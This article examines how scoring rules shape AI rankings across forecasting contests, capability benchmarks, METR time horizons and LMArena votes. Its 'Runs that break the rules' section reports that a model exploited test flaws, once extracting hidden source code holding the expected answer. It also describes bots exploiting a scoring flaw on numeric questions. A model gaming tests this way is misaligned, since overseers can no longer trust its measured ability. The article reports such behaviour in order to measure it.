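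The 99 shared questions all had equal weight. Some of the 198 qualifying questions had different weights because their outcomes were likely to be related. The same ten bots would have made the team without those weights.

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a professional team. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
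|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's reported *p*-value of 0.935. It allows for a lead of about six points for either team, so the summer result is no stronger evidence of parity than the spring one. The improvement between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.784).

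The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. On a yes/no question, a score of −20.03 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals did. If the professionals gave it 70%, the bots gave it about 57%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8%.

A bot team's score depends heavily on which bots it includes. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Adding weak bots pulls the median away from the better forecasts. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

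### Winning more questions without winning by more

In spring 2026, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each question had been a coin flip, one side would have won that many only about 1% of the time, so the professionals' lead is statistically significant when every win counts equally, as in Percent Better. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero, so the lead is not significant when the size of each win also counts.

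The result also varied by question type. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numeric ones. Without the numeric questions, its average would have been about −2.8. There were only nine multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, so these differences may not hold in a larger sample.

Metaculus has apparently not published a Brier ranking of the same forecasts, so it is unclear whether the bots would come as close to the professionals under that rule. That depends on where the bots' large wins came from. Suppose an event happens after the professionals gave it 1% and the bots gave it 5%. The bots' gain on that question would offset their losses on 28 questions where the professionals said 90%, the bots said 85% and the event happened under the log score, but on only six such questions under the Brier score. A Brier comparison would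 also have to leave out the numeric questions or score them in another way.

### Individual ranks, totals and averages

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually on the shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. Wilson reports that in summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

The professionals can lead individually while their team only ties the bot team, because the bots seem to gain more from having their forecasts combined. In the spring season, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so each forecast already drew on the group's knowledge. Taking the median of ten such forecasts probably adds less than taking the median of forecasts from ten bots built by different developers. The professionals also had three days for each question, while the bots had to answer within the last hour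 and a half.

The individual rankings use total points, and an entrant gets zero for any question it misses. Switching to averages moves some bots a long way. These are four of the 20 highest totals in spring:

| | Total | Rank by total | Questions | Average | Rank by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional A | 2,505 | 1 | 99 | 25.3 | 1 |
| GreeneiBot2 | 1,926 | 10 | 94 | 20.5 | 11 |
| Professional J | 1,840 | 12 | 99 | 18.6 | 13 |
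| Preseen-Chestnut | 1,644 | 15 | 71 | 23.2 | 5 |

Nine professionals beat every bot on total score, but the bot Preseen-Chestnut beat six of the ten professionals on average score. Its average is less certain because it answered fewer questions, and the 95% interval runs from 11.2 to 35.1.

Metaculus ranks by total score because a high average over a few questions may be luck. In the full spring bot tournament, a bot that answered only 51 of 297 questions came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Ranking by total therefore measures reliability as well as accuracy. A good bot that misses ten questions because of a service outage loses the points it would probably have earned on them. A bot that is likely to do worse than the field benefits from skipping questions, since a skipped question scores zero instead of a negative number.

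### AI systems in the Metaculus Cup

The Cup sets topical questions each week. The fall 2026 edition has a $5,000 prize pool, according to Metaculus (2026). In the spring edition, people finished first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September and that no AI had won the Cup before.

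The lead had changed during the last weeks. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the standings on August 20:

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

These gaps are small for a contest with about 50 questions. On the spring FutureEval leaderboard, a typical professional's score varied by about 32 points from question to question. With the same variation, a total over 50 questions would have a standard error of about 230 points. The error in the gap between two forecasters would be smaller if their scores tended to rise and fall together, but a 40-point lead would still be narrow.

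Astral Codex Ten described people and AI systems as statistically tied after the spring Cup, because luck plays such a large part. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, treats the Cup more as an exhibition than as a strict test. Alexander also relied on the Cup to claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans. One Cup is weak evidence that they beat top humans, and the best individual forecasters in FutureEval that summer were still people.

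The Cup also rewards somewhat different skills. Under Metaculus's general tournament rules, the score covers the whole time a question is open, so a bot that updates its forecast within minutes of new information has an advantage over a person who checks once a day. FutureEval removes most of that advantage by scoring only the forecast standing when a question closes. The opponents also differ, because Metaculus selects the FutureEval professionals but anyone can enter the Cup. In spring, Laertes, the August leader, was on the bot team but ranked outside the top 20 on the individual leaderboard that included the professionals. Its developer may have improved it between the two contests.

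### Limits on extreme forecasts

Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. A team can still lose 691 head-to-head points on one question if it forecasts 0.1%, its opponent forecasts 99.9% and the event happens. Over 99 questions, that result would lower the team's average by seven points, far more than the professionals' lead in either 2026 season.

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it does not, so it is worthwhile only if the true chance is above 99.6%. Many developers therefore cap their bots' forecasts. In a survey after the fall 2025 bot tournament, seven of the 15 highest-placed prize winners used a cap, compared with four of the other 14. Among the winners, the correlation between capping and score was 0.48 (*p* = 0.005).

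This is modest evidence that capping works. The survey compared many features of the bots, which makes a few chance correlations likely, and better developers may also be more careful in other ways. A similar survey after the spring 2026 tournament tested 33 features, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Capping forecasts helps an overconfident bot, but it cannot help a well-calibrated forecaster because the log score is proper. Suppose a bot assigns 99.9% to outcomes that occur 98% of the time. Capping its forecasts at 97% improves its expected log score from −0.139 to −0.100, or 3.9 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The same cap barely improves its expected Brier score, from 0.0200 to 0.0197, so a developer preparing for a contest scored by Brier would have much less reason to add one.

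Developers had another way to gain points on numeric questions, where *p* is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual value and Metaculus halves the peer score. Metaculus at first treated some whole-number quantities, such as monthly aircraft deliveries, as continuous. Bots could submit curves with a narrow spike at each whole number, while people had to shape their curves by hand on a web page. A bot that squeezed the same probability into a fifth of the space would have a curve five times as high at the right answer and gain 50 × ln 5, or about 80 points, without predicting deliveries any better. Wilson reports that Metaculus converts such questions to a whole-number format when it discovers the problem.

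### Playing for first place

Even under a proper rule, an entrant who cares only about finishing first can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance, and this one question decides a single prize. If both say 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If one says 80%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the forecaster's expected log score by 2.8 points but raises the chance of the prize by 20 percentage points. Against 50 honest rivals, it would raise the chance from about 2% to 70%.

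Metaculus reduces this incentive by dividing the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Under this formula, the leader in the Cup would have received only 13% more than the runner-up, based on the August totals. Before March 2024, prizes grew exponentially with the score, which rewarded high totals much more steeply.

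Squaring still slightly rewards risk-taking. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% on the last question, everyone else says 60%, and the other entrants' totals are fixed. With 500 points, as in the Cup, the forecaster would maximise the expected square of their total by saying about 72%. With 5,000 points, about what the leading bots had in the spring FutureEval tournament, the best report would be 70.2%. Even with 500 points, exaggerating would raise the expected prize by only about 0.04%. This is consistent with Metaculus's description of the formula as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

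However, the formula covers only the prize money. A start-up that sells forecasts may value the publicity from winning the Cup far more than a share of $5,000, which makes the contest closer to winner-take-all for that start-up. There is no evidence that the leading bots exaggerated their forecasts for this reason.

In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a way to pick a single winner without rewarding exaggeration. Each question awards one point by lottery, and a forecaster's chance of winning it depends on how their score under a bounded proper rule compares with the others' average. Whoever collects the most points wins. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the chance of winning the point is one half plus half the difference between their scores. In the example above, saying 80% instead of 70% lowers that chance from 50% to 49.5%,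 so the forecaster does better by reporting their true forecast. The lottery adds more luck, and a contest as short as the Cup would often give first place to someone other than the best forecaster.

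## Wrong answers, repeated tries and success thresholds on capability benchmarks

Metaculus and ForecastBench score probabilities, while most tests of general AI ability mark an answer or a finished piece of work right or wrong. The organisers of these tests don't have to choose between Brier and log scores, but they do have to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with no answer, how many tries a model gets, and how often it must succeed before they say it can do a task. These decisions sometimes change the order of the models, but more often they change only how far apart the models appear.

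### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B answers 65, gets 50 right and responds "I don't know" to the other 35. A leads on accuracy, 60% to 50%. If the scoring rule subtracts one point for each wrong answer, B leads with 50 − 15 = 35 points to A's 60 − 40 = 20.

The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

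*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *c* is above *t*. A penalty of 1 point therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points above 90%. For 75% the penalty is 3 points. The preprint prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects. The threshold works like the one in the umbrella example.

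| Confidence threshold | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Model A | **60** | **46.7** | 20 | −60 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | **35** | **5** |

A has ten more right answers than B and 25 more wrong ones, so they tie when the penalty for each wrong answer is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 points. This penalty corresponds to a threshold of 29%.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a confidence threshold of zero, so even a wild guess scores at least as well as answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, graded this way and gave no credit for that answer. They argue that such grading encourages developers to build models that bluff.

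They also want the threshold written into each question's instructions. A model that isn't told the penalty has to guess how much risk to take, so its rank depends partly on whether its tendency to answer when unsure happens to suit that penalty. In the example, A may be able to answer correctly every question that B can, plus ten more. If A had withheld its 25 extra wrong answers, it would have won at every threshold. A low score after penalties can therefore come from a lack of knowledge or from a tendency to guess, and a developer can fix the guessing much more easily.

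### Accuracy and net score on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, which publishes results with and without a penalty for wrong answers. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. The implied confidence threshold is 50%, because answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

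In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, ahead of Opus 5.5, no version of which gets more than 66% right.

The published figures imply different error rates for the two leaders. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and has a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. With its net score of 54, that implies about 59% right and 5% wrong.

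| | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **68%** | 22% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | **54** | about **45** |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. It is probably the better choice for a lawyer who would act on an answer without checking it. Someone who checks every answer loses little from a wrong one and benefits from Fable 5.1's wider knowledge.

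A penalty for wrong answers doesn't always change the leader. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 came first on both accuracy and the penalised index, and the next two places were also the same. After more models were added, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed GPT-6 Astra ahead on the penalised index, 44 to 43, while Fable 5.1 led on accuracy. A one-point gap is weak evidence of which model is better. The current eight-point lead is more substantial, but Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions for version 1.1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

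*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, when the benchmark first appeared, but the penalty for wrong answers separated them. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which works out to net scores of about 0 and −10. Only three leading models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have beaten all the others.

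The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by refusing to answer. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, much as a forecast of zero sales had the best percentage error in the M5. Before version 1.1, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. The rate is useful alongside accuracy, but ranking by the rate alone would favour models that know almost nothing.

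### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models can give different answers when asked the same question again, so benchmark designers can also choose how to count repeated tries. Any-of-*k* success (pass@*k*) requires at least one right answer in *k* tries, while all-of-*k* success (pass^*k*) requires every try to be right.

Suppose model C has a 70% chance of success on each task, while model D always succeeds on 65% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

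| | Single try | Any of 4 | All of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | **70%** | **99.2%** | 24.0% |
| Model D | 65% | 65% | **65%** |

C's any-of-4 rate is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and its all-of-4 rate is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. D's rate is the same under both rules because repeating a task gives the same result. The ranking reverses because the two models' failures are spread differently across the tasks, which the single-try average doesn't measure.

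Any-of-*k* is appropriate when the right answer is easy to identify, as when a computer can check a mathematical proof. All-of-*k* suits software that runs unsupervised, such as a program that processes a company's invoices overnight.

A tester runs each question *n* times, counts the *c* right answers, and calculates the success rate for *k* tries drawn from those *n*. The all-of-*k* rate is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from the *c* right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With five right answers in six, the all-of-4 rate is 5 ÷ 15 = 33%. With four right in six, it is 1 ÷ 15 = 7%. The any-of-4 rate is 100% in both cases, because any four tries include at least one right answer.

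### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used both measures on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models and calculated the chance that a model would be right on four tries at every question in a family, or 16 tries in all.

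The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on the all-of-16 measure. The last row shows a weaker model for comparison.

| | Single try | Any of 4 | All of 4 | All of 16, whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | **97.8%** | 97.9% | **97.5%** | **92.4%** |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | **98.4%** | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
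| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The single-try and all-of-16 rankings of the 18 models are nearly identical, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Only two neighbouring pairs swapped places: Gemini 4 Carbon with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Sol takes first place on any-of-4, but its lead is only half a point, and the margins of error are more than a point each way. With 16 tries per family instead of four per question, the any-of-*k* measure cannot rank the best models, because 14 of the 18 score 100%.

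Requiring a model to get all 16 tries right widened GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 points to 29.4. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because small error rates add up over 16 tries. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. The margins of error also grew, to ±4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and ±5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, so Astra's lead over Sol is less secure than their scores of 92.4% and 86.9% suggest.

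Scoring missing answers differently changed slightly more places in the ranking than requiring consistency did. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, and each refusal counted as a failure. Without refusals, its all-of-16 score would have been 67.4%. When Kelly and colleagues counted every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct, three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6.1 Terra for eighth place.

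The amount of reasoning allowed made a much bigger difference. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 to 20 points on the all-of-16 measure, while Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed. Neon would therefore have led Astra by more than ten points if the researchers had run both at low effort.

The scores are weaker evidence of how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it. The questions are also not trivial for people. Four people tried each original question without a calculator, and the researchers discarded any question that more than one of them got wrong. On the remaining questions, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 86 of the 136. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question four times, so there is no human all-of-*k* score to compare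 with the models'.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and skilled professionals have timed more than half of them.

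METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*T* ÷ *h*)^*β*].

Here *T* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (*T* ÷ *h*)^*β* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

A difference in slope can reverse the ranking of two models. If one model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a *β* of 0.5, its 80% horizon is 8 ÷ 16 = half an hour. A second model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The first model therefore ranks higher at the 50% threshold but lower at the 80% threshold.

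Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six recent models, from the data file behind METR's own page.

| | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | **17.4 hours** | 8.5–55.1 hours | **3.1 hours** | 1.6–6.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes | 52–159 minutes |
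| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes | 32–132 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes | 24–109 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap second and third place, and the other four stay where they were. The swap depends entirely on the slopes, which are about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when calculated with the formula.

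Those slopes are probably unreliable. In a study of alternative curves, METR (2026) hid groups of related tasks, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the hidden results. The predictions were best when every model had the same slope. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so ranking models by either horizon gives the same order.

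The same study shows that failing a few easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The actual failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and extended the 50% horizon into long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7.2 hours, but changed most other models' by no more than 10%.

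At a model's 80% horizon, its reliability on a particular task can be well above or below 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates this with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was therefore closer to model D than to model C.

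### Two thresholds, one trend

The choice of threshold has had little effect on the measured speed of progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that in METR's first results, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR still describes the two trends as very similar. It now estimates a doubling time of about 129 days for models released after 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

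Comparisons between individual models vary more. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. From Opus 4.5 to the early Mythos Preview, which METR added five months later, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold.

Equal ratios between time horizons can also reflect unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They let task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

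Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on hidden tasks with the Brier score, the log score and the threshold losses described earlier, and the curves did better than a common-slope version of METR's curve on every measure. A threshold loss suits this test because at 50% it depends only on where a curve places the 50% horizon. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and many of the differences for single systems could be due to chance. When they estimated each system's ability directly and rescaled the results, the numbers almost matched METR's original horizons. Their work casts more doubt on the distances between systems than on their order.

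### Runs that break the rules

In June 2026, how cheating was scored changed a model's time horizon far more than any success threshold had. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
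| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks just behind Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating attempts are counted as successes or excluded, it ranks far ahead of every model in the earlier table. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend, since the model did not do the task. Counting it as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

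METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only five of which take people that long. Its page records no additions after May 2026, so there are no comparable pairs of horizons for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had earlier argued about whether all-or-nothing grading could make progress look sudden. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly.

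In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, gets each digit right with the same independent probability, and earns credit only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong digits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
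| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

As models improve, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The probability of a fully correct answer follows the formula for all-of-*k* success, with digits in place of tries, so for a ten-digit answer the per-digit probability is raised to the tenth power. This cannot reverse the order of two models that both follow the formula, but it can make a steady improvement look like a breakthrough.

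The argument proves that grading can create a jump, but it doesn't show that grading created every jump. Several replies found jumps that remained under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) measured models' performance on two multiple-choice tests over the course of training. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after a model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

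The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also questions Schaeffer and colleagues' test for emergence. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as emergent, though most readers would call the last step a jump.

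Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), doubted the abilities for a different reason. They attributed the abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. This explanation concerns what the abilities consist of, so it doesn't depend on whether the graph is smooth.

Later experiments suggest that luck in training produces some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition that differed only in their random starting points. Their results fell into a good cluster and a bad one, even when the score was continuous. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump just because the larger model landed in the good cluster. However, that continuous score was the loss on the worst token in each answer, so one bad token could still decide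 the result, as it does when the whole answer must be right.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used no task scores and found that features of the text models produced, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment in training. Those models were small, and a change during one model's training is different from a gap between models of different sizes. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

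## Combining many results into one capability ranking

Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tests and model B scores 60, 52 and 52. A has the higher mean, 63.3 to 54.7, but B scores higher on two of the three tests. Anyone who combines several tests into one leaderboard has to choose whether to rank models by mean score, by number of tests won or by some other rule.

A mean counts the size of each win, so it depends on each test's weight. A is 30 points ahead on the first test and 2 behind on each of the others, so A leads as long as the first test has more than 2 ÷ 32 = 6.25% of the weight. A win rate ignores the size of the wins but depends on which other models are included. Suppose we add model C, with scores of 80, 40 and 40, and then model D, with 70, 44 and 44.

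| | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | With C | With C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **63.3** | 33% | 67% | **78%** |
| Model B | 54.7 | **67%** | 67% | 67% |

A beats both newcomers on every test, while B loses to both on the first. A therefore overtakes B in the combined ranking, although B still beats A on two of the three tests. With more tests, adding a single newcomer can reverse the order, as in the earlier example of five forecasting tasks.

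### HELM's change of method

Stanford University's HELM was one of the first large attempts to run many language models on the same tests. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and ranked 30 models by mean win rate. The tests used different units, and a win rate avoids converting them to a common scale.

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (Perlitz et al., 2023) reports that removing a low-ranked model could change which model ranked first on HELM, because the rankings depended on which other models were included.

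In March 2025 the HELM team launched HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that ranks models by their mean score on five tests. Adding a model no longer changes the order of the others, but the team now has to put every test on the same scale. In one of the tests, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and HELM converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. If all the good models got marks between 7 and 9, they would differ by at most 0.22 on the new scale, and WildBench would have little influence on their order. By contrast, the forecasts of total sales had a large influence on the M5 ranking, because teams' errors on them varied so much.

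### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies to any method that uses only each test's ranking of the models. With three or more models, no such method can always preserve an order that every test agrees on, avoid letting one test decide the whole ranking, and make the order of two models depend only on how the tests rank those two. Win rates fail the last condition. Mean scores avoid the theorem because they use the size of the differences between models, but they require the tests to have comparable scales.

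Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of the models differed between its tests. They measured its sensitivity by how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should not matter, such as adding other models to a rank-based benchmark. In both groups, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

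If model A beats model B on every test, A has the higher mean score under any weights and the higher win rate against any set of other models. If each model wins some tests, their order depends on the weights or on which other models are included.

Stability is a poor goal by itself, because a suite of ten nearly identical arithmetic tests would give a very stable ranking, but only of arithmetic ability. Zhang and Hardt looked for the changes that would disturb a ranking most, so their figures describe a bad case rather than the effect of adding a typical new model.

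### Ranking models by votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed tests. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating *R* such that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)].

A model rated 70 points above another wins about 60% of the votes between them, and a model rated 10 points above wins about 51%. The fitted ratings make the actual votes most probable. Unlike a plain win rate, they account for opponents' strength, so a model gains little from beating weak opponents.

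Voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024, LMArena's *Does Style Matter?* introduced style control, which adds differences in the two answers' length, headings, bold text and lists to the rating model as predictors of the vote. Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B, but A's answers are longer, and that much extra length would win 55% of votes between equally good models. Subtracting the log-odds gives ln(60/40) − ln(55/45) = 0.205, so A would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long. Its lead falls from 70 rating points to about 36.

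Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. These are some of the changes in rank, with ties sharing a place:

| | Votes alone | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

When LMArena adjusted its ranking for answer length and formatting, the leader stayed the same, but two small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell well below larger ones. LMArena made this adjustment, called style control, the default in 2025.

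The correction can go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes better for covering more, and a regression on votes cannot fully separate that benefit from a liking for length. The correction also misses other stylistic traits that appeal to voters. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, entered the ranking in second place, or fifth with style control. The version that Meta released came 32nd.

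### Two votes out of about 60,000

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) was enough to move GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

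Upsets like these have the most influence on a rating. The fitting procedure sets each model's rating so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number. If a model loses a vote it had a 95% chance of winning, deleting that vote lowers its expected wins by 0.95 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its rating has to rise. For a model with 2,000 votes, mostly against fairly even opponents, deleting two such losses adds roughly 0.8 points to a rating whose standard error would be about 9 points.

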